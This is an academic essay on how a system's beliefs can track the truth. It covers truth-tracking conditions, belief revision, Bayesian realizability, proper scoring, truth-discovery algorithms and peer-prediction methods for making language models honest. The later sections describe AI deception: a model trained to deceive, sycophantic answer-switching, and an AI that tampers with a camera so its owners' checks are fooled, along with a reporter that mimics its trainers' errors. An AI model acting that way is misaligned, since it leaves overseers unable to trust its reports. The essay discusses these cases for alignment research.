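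Mercier and colleagues show that requiring certainty only about what Peano arithmetic can *prove* doesn't avoid the problem if the Gaifman condition stays. They work from simple sentences to complex ones. Suppose the probabilities of "0 has ψ", "1 has ψ" and so on are already 1 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones. If some number has ψ, one of these sentences has probability 1, so by the Gaifman condition "some number has ψ" does too. If no number has ψ, every finite list of these sentences has probability 0 of containing a true one, and "some number has ψ" also has probability 0. Every true arithmetical sentence therefore has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0, so Tarski's theorem applies again.

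The Gaifman condition is therefore the one to remove. We must also give up the assumption that the only objects are the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, because it implies the condition. Limit-computable probabilities then become possible. We can go through all sentences in order, accepting each one unless what we have already accepted refutes it, and give accepted sentences probability 1 and the rest 0. Starting from different possible observations produces different probability functions, and a weighted average of these can be updated on evidence.

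Even without the Gaifman condition, no computable function meets the remaining requirements. If a program could compute the probabilities, we could use it to go through the sentences and choose φ or ¬φ each time, keeping the joint probability of everything chosen so far above 0. The result would be a computable, complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. Mercier and colleagues don't regard limit-computability as a good substitute, because nobody knows at any finite stage how close the current guess is.

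Mercier and colleagues leave open how to define a computable function that learns logic as it goes. Logical induction seems to be at least a partial answer. Its prices are computable every day because they aren't yet coherent, but there is still no guarantee at any finite stage.

A designer can also restrict the language so that "some" and "every" range only over a fixed finite list. A program can then check all the cases, which makes computable probabilities possible. Mercier and colleagues reject this restriction as too severe for science. The restricted language suits questions about the few thousand drugs in a hospital's database, but it can't express "My credence about metronidazole will never rise above 0.5", because that sentence concerns every future day.

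## Defining what it is for beliefs to track the truth

A knowledge base can satisfy every axiom of KD45 while most of its entries are wrong, and a logical inductor can become certain of a false axiom about drugs. To rule out such errors, the designer has to require that the metronidazole entry depend on what metronidazole does. Philosophers call this dependence truth-tracking and usually define it by what the believer would have thought if the facts had been different. Learning theorists instead ask whether a method ends up with the right answer, and statisticians compare credences with what happens.

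### Nozick's conditions

In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person S knows p when four conditions hold. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, sets them out as follows:

1. p is true.
2. S believes p.
3. If p weren't true, S wouldn't believe p.
4. If p were true, S would believe p.

The third condition, called sensitivity, requires that S not believe p in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which p is false. The fourth requires that S still believe p in nearby worlds in which p is true.

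Suppose that metronidazole does interact with alcohol, and that the hospital's system believes this because the label warns against drinking. A cautious manufacturer might have printed the same warning if there were no interaction, so the belief is true but not sensitive. The system's belief that disulfiram interacts with alcohol is more sensitive, because doctors prescribe disulfiram for that reaction, and the sources would be very different if it didn't occur.

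Nozick amended the conditions to handle the case of a grandmother who sees her grandson playing and believes that he is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him at home and tell her that he was fine, so she would still believe it. Yet she clearly knows that he is well. Nozick therefore held the method fixed, requiring that if p were false and S used the same method, S wouldn't believe p. If the grandson were sick and she looked at him, she would see that he was sick. But the designer of a database then has to decide what counts as the same method, because "reading labels" and "reading this manufacturer's labels" can give different verdicts on the same belief. Barrington argues that Nozick gives no principled way to choose, and that a very narrow description of the method fixes the evidence itself, so that no belief could be sensitive.

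A standard counterexample, which *Where Sensitivity Don’t Work* (2018) traces to Vogel (1987) and Sosa (1999), concerns a man who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his building. He seems to know it will soon be in the basement, but if it got stuck on the way, he would still believe it had arrived. Predictions about patients have the same problem. If the next person to drink on disulfiram were a rare exception, the system would still have predicted a reaction.

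Barrington also describes a belief that meets all four conditions but doesn't seem to be knowledge. A patient can choose between a reliable medical test and one that a mass of evidence has discredited. By an extraordinary coincidence, the evidence is misleading and the discredited test is very accurate. The patient picks the discredited test and believes its result. Barrington concedes that Nozick, who didn't require a knower to have good evidence, could count the belief as knowledge.

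### Safety

Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard replaced sensitivity with safety, which requires that S know p only if S could not easily have believed p falsely. In Sosa's version, if S were to believe p, p would be true. This is the contrapositive of sensitivity, but the two conditions are not equivalent, because a counterfactual can be true when its contrapositive is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives an example from the philosopher David Lewis. "If Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone" can be true even though Boris would have gone if Olga had stayed away. The belief about the rubbish is safe if bags hardly ever get stuck, because it is then true in all the worlds close to ours.

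Safety also fits better with deduction than sensitivity does. I know that I have hands, and it follows that I am not a handless brain in a vat. If I were one, I would still believe that I wasn't, so the sensitivity condition implies that I know the premise but not the conclusion. Worlds where I am a handless brain in a vat are remote, so both beliefs are safe. This matters for a knowledge base that derives most of what it believes, because under the sensitivity condition it could know its premises, reason correctly, and still not know the result.

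Juan Comesaña's counterexample to safety (2005) involves a Halloween party at Andy's house. Judy stands at a crossroads and tells every guest that the party is down the left road. Andy doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she will tell him the same thing and then phone Andy, who will move the party. A guest who nearly dressed up as Michael asks Judy the way. The guest seems to know where the party is, but could easily have been wrong.

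The chapter *Safety* replies that the guest had already decided against the disguise before meeting Judy, so worlds with the disguise are no longer close. If the guest had decided by tossing a coin, we would be less inclined to call the belief knowledge. In *Knowledge Under Threat*, Bogardus similarly argues that a risk just before someone forms a belief doesn't make the belief unsafe, but then offers a new counterexample.

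These disputes depend on which worlds count as close. Williamson accepts that we can't settle this without already judging whether the person knows, and so describes the condition as circular. That is acceptable for Williamson, who wants to clarify the structure of knowledge rather than define it. But a designer couldn't use the condition as a specification.

Both conditions involve truth because they mention p itself as well as the belief in p. To establish that the metronidazole entry is safe, we need to know that metronidazole interacts with alcohol, because the actual world is one of the close worlds. We need to know less to assess sensitivity alone. If we discovered that manufacturers print warnings whether or not there is an interaction, we could conclude that the entry is insensitive without knowing whether metronidazole interacts with alcohol. But to discover this about manufacturers,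 we would need to know whether some other drugs interact with alcohol.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, uses "truth-tracking" in a looser sense that is easier to test, looking for the routes by which a fact can change a system's output. For example, the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" may come from a calibrated instrument or from a language model trained on many similar sentences. The sentence means the same in both cases, but only the instrument's reading would have been different if the sample had been. A model trained only on text may inherit corrections that people made before its training. If a manufacturer later removes the alcohol from a cough syrup, the change can't affect the model's output unless someone connects the model to current records. Reynolds also requires that checks be sufficiently independent of the original answer and that the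 resulting revision be an improvement, which in this example can be confirmed only by someone who knows what is in the syrup.

### Learning in the limit

Formal learning theory began with E. Mark Gold's work on language learning (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*, philosophers such as Hilary Putnam, Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly developed it as a normative framework for scientific reasoning. The learner starts with a class of possible worlds and receives an endless series of observations. In the basic setting, every observation is true, and every observable truth eventually appears. A method identifies a world in the limit if, whenever that world is actual, the method always conjectures exactly that world from some stage on. It tracks the truth over the class if it does this for every world in the class. The learner need not know when it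 has reached that stage.

Some classes cannot be learned by any method. Suppose a drug's interaction with alcohol either lasts some whole number of days after the last dose or is permanent, and studies only report lower bounds, such as "at least 30 days". A learner that never concludes "permanent" fails if the interaction is permanent. If the learner concludes "permanent" after a report of "at least 30 days", the interaction may last exactly 30 days, and no later report will contradict the conclusion. If the learner returns to "30 days" after enough repetitions of the same report, a permanent interaction could produce a long run of "at least 30 days", then a long run of "at least 31 days", and so on, and the learner would change its mind forever.

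Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2014), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, asked which rules for revising beliefs can learn every class that is learnable at all. Each rule starts with a ranking of worlds by plausibility, and the system believes whatever holds in the most plausible world or worlds. They compared three rules, all of which satisfy the AGM conditions for rational revision:

- Conditioning deletes every world that the new observation rules out.
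- Lexicographic revision moves all the worlds that fit the observation ahead of all those that don't, and otherwise keeps the old order.
- Minimal revision moves only the most plausible of the fitting worlds to the front.

Their example of the difference has three worlds. In a medical version, a new drug taken with alcohol causes only flushing (F), only vomiting (V), or both (B). Doctors report reactions that occur, but never the absence of a reaction. Suppose the truth is B and the system initially ranks the worlds F, V, B, from most to least plausible. The table shows the ranking after each report.

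| Report | Conditioning | Lexicographic | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | F, V, B | F, V, B | F, V, B |
| Flushing | F, B | F, B, V | F, V, B |
| Vomiting | B | B, V, F | V, F, B |
| Flushing | B | B, F, V | F, V, B |
| Vomiting | B | B, V, F | V, F, B |

Conditioning and lexicographic revision settle on B after two reports. Minimal revision alternates between F and V forever because it retains nothing of the earlier report. Another starting order wouldn't help. If B started ahead of F or level with it, the system could never identify F, since B fits every report of flushing. The same is true of V, so F and V must both start ahead of B, and then the system never reaches B.

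Baltag and colleagues prove that conditioning and lexicographic revision can learn every learnable class if the starting order is suitable, and that minimal revision can't. A suitable order may have no most plausible possibility, and standard theories of belief revision exclude such orders. For example, suppose an interaction lasts some whole number of days, and studies report only upper bounds, such as "at most 14 days". If the system starts by believing "3 days" and the truth is 10, every report will fit its belief, so it will never have a reason to change it. The system should instead believe the longest duration that the reports allow. Longer durations must then always be more plausible than shorter ones, so before the first report no duration is the most plausible.

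Minimal revision does better in some settings. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* that it can learn any finite class if doctors also report the absence of reactions and every report is true. The system can start by treating all worlds as equally plausible. The guarantee does not hold if some reports are false, even if someone later corrects them all.

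Conditioning can't cope with errors either. Suppose the truth is F, but a clerk files a false report of vomiting and later replaces it with "no vomiting". Conditioning deletes F at the first report and can't bring it back. Lexicographic revision only changes the order, from F, V, B to V, B, F and then back to F, V, B. Baltag and colleagues show that lexicographic revision still learns everything learnable, provided that both positive and negative reports are possible, there are finitely many errors, and each error is eventually corrected. The last condition is hard to assume for metronidazole, because the label and the trial disagree and neither has been corrected.

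In this definition, the modeller stipulates which world is actual and which reports are true in it. The learner gets only the reports. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (2016) points out that no method can tell two worlds apart if they agree on everything observable.

### Bayesian convergence and realizability

For systems with credences, the corresponding result is that Bayesian updating converges on the truth. Suppose a system starts with equal credence in two hypotheses: that a drug causes a reaction in 10% of patients who drink, and that it causes one in 50%. A reaction is five times as probable under the second hypothesis, so each one divides the odds on the first by 5. Each patient without a reaction multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If 2 of the first 20 patients react, the odds on the 10% hypothesis are 1.8¹⁸/5², or about 1,574 to 1. If 10% is the true rate and patients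 react independently, the system's credence in it approaches 1 with probability 1.

This depends on realizability, the assumption that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the system considers and has a positive starting probability. Suppose the real rate is 25%. After 100 patients with 25 reactions, the odds are 1.8⁷⁵/5²⁵, or about 47 to 1 in favour of 10%. After 400 patients with 100 reactions, they are about 4.8 million to 1. The system becomes practically certain of a false hypothesis because the alternative fits the data worse.

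The system can't detect this from its own probabilities. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian assigns probability 1 to its own eventual convergence on the truth. The system with two hypotheses does so whether the real rate is 10% or 25%. A statistician could notice that 25 reactions in 100 patients fit neither hypothesis well, but only by looking beyond those hypotheses. Truth enters the convergence theorem through realizability, which is an assumption about how the system's hypotheses relate to the world.

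### Scoring credences against outcomes

A designer who wants to assess credences now, instead of waiting for the limit, can use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the reported probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. The table gives the scores for four possible reports about metronidazole. The last column gives the expected score of each report for a system with a credence of 0.4.

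| Reported probability | Score if it interacts | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

The system does best by reporting 0.4. In general, if its credence is p and it reports r, it expects a score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²,

which is lowest only when r = p. A rule is strictly proper if, as here, reporting one's actual credence is always the unique best choice. Many natural rules aren't. If we used the plain difference instead of its square, the same system would expect 0.48 from reporting 0.4 but only 0.40 from reporting 0, so it would do better to exaggerate.

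A strictly proper rule gives the system a reason to report its credence, but that credence can still be badly wrong. To calculate the actual score, we need to know whether metronidazole interacts with alcohol. Without the outcome, we can calculate only the expected score, which always improves as the credence approaches 0 or 1, whether or not the drug interacts with alcohol. A system with a credence of 0.01 has an expected score of 0.0099, compared with 0.24 for a credence of 0.4, where lower is better. If a tester uses the label as the outcome, a system that reports 0.99 gets an almost perfect score of 0.0001, but its actual score is 0.9801 if metronidazole doesn't interact with alcohol.

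The argument for proper scoring also assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome. The patient who drinks if and only if the system reports a probability below 1/2 violates this assumption. The best possible score, 0.25, comes from reporting exactly 1/2. That report prompts the nurse to phone, and the patient stays sober. A system that took this into account would report 1/2 while being certain that he won't drink.

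### Dropping truth and keeping justification

None of these definitions gives the system a way to test whether its own beliefs are true, but that doesn't make them wrong. A doctor can define a cured infection as one in which no bacteria remain, even if no test can detect the last few. The definitions let a designer prove that one method is better than another, or test methods in a simulation where the programmer has fixed the facts, but they can't show that the metronidazole entry is correct.

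A forum post from 2026 argues, more radically, that we should drop truth from the definition of knowledge and keep only justified belief. In its main example, an experienced guide has led groups across the same frozen lake every February for twenty years. After weeks of hard frost, the guide says "I know the ice is safe to cross" and takes a group over, but the ice has a hidden flaw and breaks on the way back. The author compares this with a lake that has no flaw, where the guide has the same evidence. If the guide knows in one case but not in the other, knowledge depends on something that plays no part in the guide's reasoning. The author concludes that "I know" expresses enough justification to act on, given the stakes, and that truth adds nothing at the moment of decision.

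One reply concerns the word "know". Hannon, in *‘Knows’ Entails Truth*, observes that people withdraw a claim to know something when it turns out to be false. Once the ice had broken, the guide would probably say "I thought I knew". Apparent exceptions include "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers", said by someone who is aware that bacteria cause them. Hannon's explanation is that the speaker temporarily adopts other people's point of view. *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection* (2014) reports five experiments in which people's paraphrases suggested that such uses are not literal.

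*Proof that Knowledge Entails Truth* avoids relying on usage. Applied to the lake, its argument is:

1. If the guide knows that the ice is safe, the guide knows whether or not it is safe.
2. If the ice is not safe and the guide knows whether or not it is, the guide knows that it is not safe.
3. Nobody can know both that the ice is safe and that it isn't.

So if the ice isn't safe, the guide doesn't know that it is. The argument is valid, but someone who thinks knowledge is only justified belief would probably reject the second premise. On that view, the guide could "know whether or not" the ice is safe by having a well-justified wrong answer.

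I think a better reply is that removing truth from the definition of knowledge doesn't remove the need for it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes truth as the standard of correctness for belief, which distinguishes believing from imagining. Justification also depends on truth. Weeks of hard frost justify crossing because ice is usually safe after such weather, whereas a ritual the guide performed just as carefully would not. The forum post allows for this, since it accepts that truth defines calibration and eliminates bad hypotheses. It is also right that the two guides deserve equal trust before they cross. But a hospital has to choose its sources as well as act on them, and without truth it couldn't explain why a good trial should outweigh a thousand copies of the same label.

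## Estimating what is true from sources that disagree

For a good trial to outweigh a thousand copies of a label, the designer needs to know which sources are reliable. The designer could count each source's mistakes if there were an answer key, but otherwise has only the sources' claims to go on. Belnap's four values can record that the sources disagree about metronidazole, but a doctor needs an estimate of which are right.

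Truth discovery methods estimate the truth of claims and the reliability of sources together. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*, state the underlying principle that true claims are those that trustworthy sources make, and trustworthy sources are those that make believable claims. This is circular, but a program can start with a guess and repeatedly update its estimates until they stop changing.

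### The Dawid–Skene model

The best-known statistical version comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate how often different observers make errors in patients' records when nobody knows the true answer. Their model treats the true answer as a hidden variable and gives each observer a separate error rate for each possible true answer. It could therefore represent a cautious manufacturer, who rarely omits a real interaction but often warns of one that doesn't exist.

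A simpler version gives each source i a single number pᵢ, the probability that its answer to any question is right. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone answers. Then the odds on "yes" are the product of

- pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) for each source that answers "yes", and
- (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ for each source that answers "no".

Multiplying is valid only if the sources' errors are independent, meaning that, given the true answer, one source's response carries no information about another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption. Most methods also assume that each question has exactly one true answer, according to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), which gives books with several authors as an exception. Another might be whether a drug interacts with alcohol, if it does so only at high doses.

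Here are some invented answers from four databases to the question "Does this drug interact with alcohol?"

| Drug | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disulfiram | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Diazepam | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Warfarin | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Amoxicillin | no | no | no | yes |
| Metronidazole | yes | yes | no | no |

The vote on metronidazole is tied. To start the algorithm, we give each database one point for each answer that agrees with the majority and half a point for the tie. C gets 4.5 out of 5, or 0.9, and the others get 0.7. The odds against an interaction with metronidazole are then (0.9/0.1 × 0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.7/0.3)², or about 3.9 to 1, so the probability of an interaction falls from 0.5 to 0.21.

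Next we recalculate each database's reliability by averaging the probabilities that its five answers are right. C rises to 0.93 and D to 0.75, while A and B fall to 0.63. With these values, the probability of an interaction is 0.07, and another round lowers it to 0.02. With further rounds, the reliabilities approach 1 for C, 0.8 for D and 0.6 for A and B. Alternating between estimating the answers and the reliabilities in this way is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm in the title of Dawid and Skene's paper. Five questions are too few to show that C is always right, but the method has used the other four drugs to break the tie.

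TruthFinder, published in 2008 for websites that contradict one another, uses the same circular calculation with different formulas. A source's reliability is the average score of its claims. In the basic version, a claim's score is 1 minus the probability that all its sources are wrong, again assuming they err independently. If every database starts with a reliability of 0.9, both answers about metronidazole score 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. C's reliability then becomes 0.997 and the others' 0.978, so "no" scores higher, at 0.9999 against 0.9995. These scores are useful as a ranking but not as probabilities, since two contradictory claims can't both be almost certain. In the full algorithm, conflicting claims lower each other's scores.

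### When one source copies another

Suppose metronidazole does not interact with alcohol, warfarin does, and database B's staff stop reading studies and copy A's entries instead. B's answer then changes to "yes" for diazepam and "no" for warfarin. We rerun the same Dawid–Skene calculation.

| Probability that metronidazole interacts | Votes | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four databases independent | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
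| B copies A | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.9995 |

The algorithm now gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1. A and B agree on every drug, so their estimated reliability approaches 1. D's estimated reliability falls because no other source shares its answer about amoxicillin, and that weakens the case against an interaction, which rests on C and D. C's reliability approaches 0.6 and D's approaches 0.4. Because D's is below 0.5, the algorithm counts D's answers as evidence for the opposite. The algorithm also gets warfarin wrong. Basic TruthFinder makes the same two mistakes on these data.

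If the designer deleted B, the remaining databases would be two to one against an interaction with metronidazole, but the designer would have to know that B was the copy. When two databases always agree, one may be a copy of the other, or both may be accurate. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, but we must already know some correct answers to recognise a mistake.

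### The flipping symmetry

Even when the sources are independent, the data fit two opposite interpretations equally well. In the example, the algorithm concludes that disulfiram interacts, metronidazole doesn't, and C is always right. The data would fit just as well if all five conclusions were reversed and every reliability p were replaced by 1 − p, so that C is always wrong, D is right 20% of the time, and A and B are right 40% of the time. This is because a source that is right with probability 0.8 about one set of facts gives the same answers, with the same probabilities, as one that is right with probability 0.2 about the opposite set. No amount of further data from these sources can show which interpretation is correct. Some probes that search a neural network for a consistent "true or false" signal have the same ambiguity.

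The algorithm found the first story because we started it from the majority's answers. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three assumptions that researchers use to choose between such stories: every source is right at least half the time, the sources are right at least half the time on average, or one particular source is right at least half the time. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) makes a similar assumption by using starting values that treat most annotators as consistent. In its tests, these values gave better results than the best of 30 random starts.

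Such an assumption can go a long way. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for labelling training data with many rough rules, cites a bound on the error rate when the sources' average accuracy ā is above one half. For n independent sources, each of which answers a given question with probability q, the bound is

e^(−2nq²(ā − 1/2)²).

With 500 sources that answer every question and are each right 60% of the time, this is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. Five hundred copies of one such source would still be wrong 40% of the time.

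The designer could also rule out the reversed story by fixing one answer in advance, such as that disulfiram interacts with alcohol. That doesn't correct the error caused by copying, because all four databases agree about disulfiram. The assumption about averages doesn't correct it either, because that assumption is true. The databases are in fact right 75% of the time on average. But if the designer establishes independently that warfarin interacts with alcohol, the estimated reliability of A and B falls, and the estimate for metronidazole moves back towards "no". A few known answers can be enough if they include one on which the sources disagree.

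### Axioms for truth discovery

Researchers usually test these algorithms on data with known answers. Singleton and Booth instead ask which general conditions a reasonable algorithm should meet. In their framework, an algorithm takes a record of who claims what and ranks the sources by trustworthiness and the claims by believability. Their main axioms are:

- **Coherence.** Suppose we can pair off two sources' claims so that the second source's claim is at least as believable in every pair and more believable in at least one. Then the second source ranks higher. The same holds for two claims and the sources behind them.
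- **Symmetry.** Renaming the sources, claims or questions makes no difference.
- **Unanimity and Groundedness.** No claim ranks above one that every source makes, or below one that no source makes.
- **Monotonicity.** If a claim ranks level with another or above it, and then gains a supporter, it ranks strictly above.
- **Per-component independence.** Data with no connection to a group of sources and claims, even through a chain of other sources and questions, don't affect the rankings within that group.

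They also consider per-object independence, under which only the answers about metronidazole can affect how those answers rank. They think an algorithm should violate this condition, which is incompatible with Coherence, Symmetry and Monotonicity together. Suppose two databases disagree about metronidazole, and no other database has an answer for it. They also disagree about warfarin, but two more databases give the same answer as the second. Per-object independence and Symmetry make the metronidazole answers tie, and with Monotonicity they rank the second database's warfarin answer higher. By Coherence, the second database is then more trustworthy, so its metronidazole answer must rank higher too, which contradicts the tie.

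Singleton and Booth check four algorithms. Voting counts the sources that support each claim and treats all sources as equally trustworthy. SC-Voting uses the same counts but ranks sources by how well supported their claims are. Sums works in rounds, giving each source the total score of its claims and each claim the total score of its sources, then dividing by the highest score. UnboundedSums skips the division and keeps only the rankings, which stop changing after finitely many rounds.

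| Axiom | Voting | SC-Voting | Sums | UnboundedSums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, for sources | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Coherence, for claims | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Symmetry, Unanimity, Groundedness | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | no | unproved |
| Per-component independence | yes | for claims only | no | yes |
| Per-object independence (undesirable) | yes | yes | no | no |

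The failure of Sums would matter to a hospital that added ten heart-drug databases, all with the same forty entries and no mention of alcohol. The new databases' scores would be so much larger that the division would drive every score for A, B, C and D towards 0, and Sums would end up ranking all four databases, and all their claims about alcohol, equally.

Groundedness and Monotonicity rule out the reversed story by assuming that support from even the worst source counts in a claim's favour. Monotonicity also assumes that sources don't collude, because it requires a claim to rise in the ranking even when the added support comes from a source that copies another. Singleton and Booth consider a weaker version, in which extra support never lowers a claim's rank. This removes the impossibility, but an algorithm that ranks everything equally then satisfies all four conditions. They acknowledge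 that their framework "risks simply to find consensus among sources, rather than the truth". To study truth, they suggest adding the possible states of the world to the model.

### Paying for honest reports

So far the sources have had no reason to lie. When they do, the designer might pay them for honesty, but applying the scoring rules of the previous section requires knowing whether metronidazole interacts. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, scores a report against another person's report instead.

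Suppose a pharmacist who believes in the interaction expects 80% of colleagues to say "yes", while one who doesn't expects 50%. The mechanism converts each pharmacist's answer into the matching forecast and gives it a Brier score against a randomly chosen colleague's answer. A believer expects a score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 from saying "yes" and a worse score, 0.25, from saying "no", because "no" is converted into the 50% forecast. The mechanism needs the 80% and 50% figures in advance.

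Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes that requirement by asking everyone for two things: an answer, and a prediction of how the others will answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the formula. Let x̄ₖ be the fraction of people who give answer k, ȳₖ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for k, and yₖ one person's own prediction. A person who answers j receives

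log(x̄ⱼ/ȳⱼ) + α Σₖ x̄ₖ log(yₖ/x̄ₖ),

where α is a positive weight. The second part rewards accurate predictions. The first rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 35% of pharmacists say "no" and the mean prediction was 20%, "no" earns ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.56. If 65% say "yes" and the mean prediction was 78%, "yes" earns −0.18, even though it is the majority answer.

People can expect honest answers to score well because they reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who doubts the interaction will expect doubt to be more common than the believers predict, and so expects "no" to score well. Truthful reporting is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest. The result requires a large group whose members start from the same prior probabilities. Their private opinions must be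 independent draws from one distribution, and different opinions must lead to different expectations about the group.

None of these conditions involves the facts about alcohol. If every pharmacist learned from the same mistaken textbook, the serum would elicit honest reports of the textbook's mistake. The flipping symmetry also returns. Mytsyk and colleagues show that a group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe, and predicts accordingly, scores as well on its answers as an honest group.

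### Experiments with language models

Mytsyk and colleagues used the serum to train a small language model, SmolLM3-3B, to stop changing its answers to please users. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 responses from the model, treated them as answers from 64 people, and rewarded each one according to the formula. The training did not rely on knowing the correct answers. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when a user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

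The 64 responses come from one network, so they can reveal at most what that network already tends to believe. That was enough here because the model often had the right answer and abandoned it. To avoid the reversed solution, Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the model being mostly truthful at the start. Two of their training runs, one without the reward for predictions, collapsed onto a single answer.

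In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had several models judge whether another model's answers were correct. For each pair of judges, they split the questions into two sets and counted the four combinations of verdicts in each set, which gives two 2 × 2 tables. The reward is the product of the tables' determinants. If each set has ten questions, and the judges both call four answers correct, both call four incorrect and disagree once each way, each determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15, and the reward is 225. Chen and colleagues prove that honest verdicts maximise a judge's expected reward whatever the others do. But a judge that reverses every verdict gets two determinants of −15 and the same reward of 225. Their learning method keeps the judges close to a starting policy, which they suggest should be truthful. They report gains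 in factual accuracy of more than 10% over existing methods.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps a small "expert" model predict another model's answer. They prove that honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium if all the models share the same prior probabilities, and approximately an equilibrium if their priors vary but the pool is large and representative. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive. Retraining it with scores from a 0.135-billion-parameter expert recovered most of its lost accuracy. A model asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, whereas peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size.

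The method did less well where a drug database would need it. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of liars among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single liar scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three liars scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest participants usually still scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four were lying.

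Models can also agree on a falsehood without intending to deceive. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make more of the same mistakes when they share a developer or an architecture, and when they are individually more accurate. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of models exchanged views on claims the researchers knew to be false. Groups of the smallest models reliably became confident in these claims. Groups of twelve Gemma-4B models ended with an average credence of 0.79 in them, while groups of twelve Llama models ended at 0.14.

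Whether polling several models helps depends on what it is compared with. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, on all seven benchmarks tested, consensus among different models beat a single model that judged its own candidate answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best of them, answering 84.3% of questions correctly compared with 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. I don't think the two results conflict, because the Colombian study used an answer key to identify the best model, and a hospital without one would not know which model to follow.

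## Why correct feedback does not guarantee honest answers

Suppose the hospital does have an answer key for disulfiram, warfarin and a few hundred other drugs, and its pharmacists can reward a system for giving the right answers. They also want the system to say what it believes about drugs for which they can't determine the answers themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, posed the general problem of how to train a system to report what it knows about things its trainers can't observe.

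Their example is an AI that guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and chooses one whose predicted video people like. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce video that looks just as good. An AI that correctly predicts the video after tampering must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, so the owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

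The trainers could add a second output to the model, a "reporter" that answers questions using the same internal calculations, and train it on cases where people are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator converts the model's representation of the vault into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so they score equally well in training. If the trainers mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

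### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues make the problem precise with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables affect which others. Some variables describe the environment, some are decisions, and some are utilities, the quantities that training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

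In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather:

- Sunshine, Y, affects three measurements: temperature, rainfall and wind speed.
- The agent sees the measurements and a question, Q, and gives an answer, D.
- The reward, U, depends on the question, the answer and the measurements.

There is no arrow from Y to U because the developers have no record of the sunshine and so can't make the reward depend on it. Sunshine is "latent" for them, while the measurements are "observable". It is latent for the agent too, but the agent may be able to infer it. Sometimes people and an AI receive the same data, such as a drone's laser scans, but only the AI can interpret them.

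An agent is "robustly capable" if it earns the highest possible expected reward however the environment changes. Suppose the wind gauge gets stuck on "no wind", the agent learns of this, and the developers check its answers against another weather station. A robustly capable agent will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

### When honest answers are also true

The formal definitions use two models of the world. One is correct, and the other contains the agent's beliefs. Write P\* for probabilities in the correct model and Pᴬ for the agent's own. For a question about Y:

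- The answer y is truthful if and only if Y = y.
- The answer y is honest if and only if Pᴬ(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pᴬ(Y = z | observations) for every possible value z.

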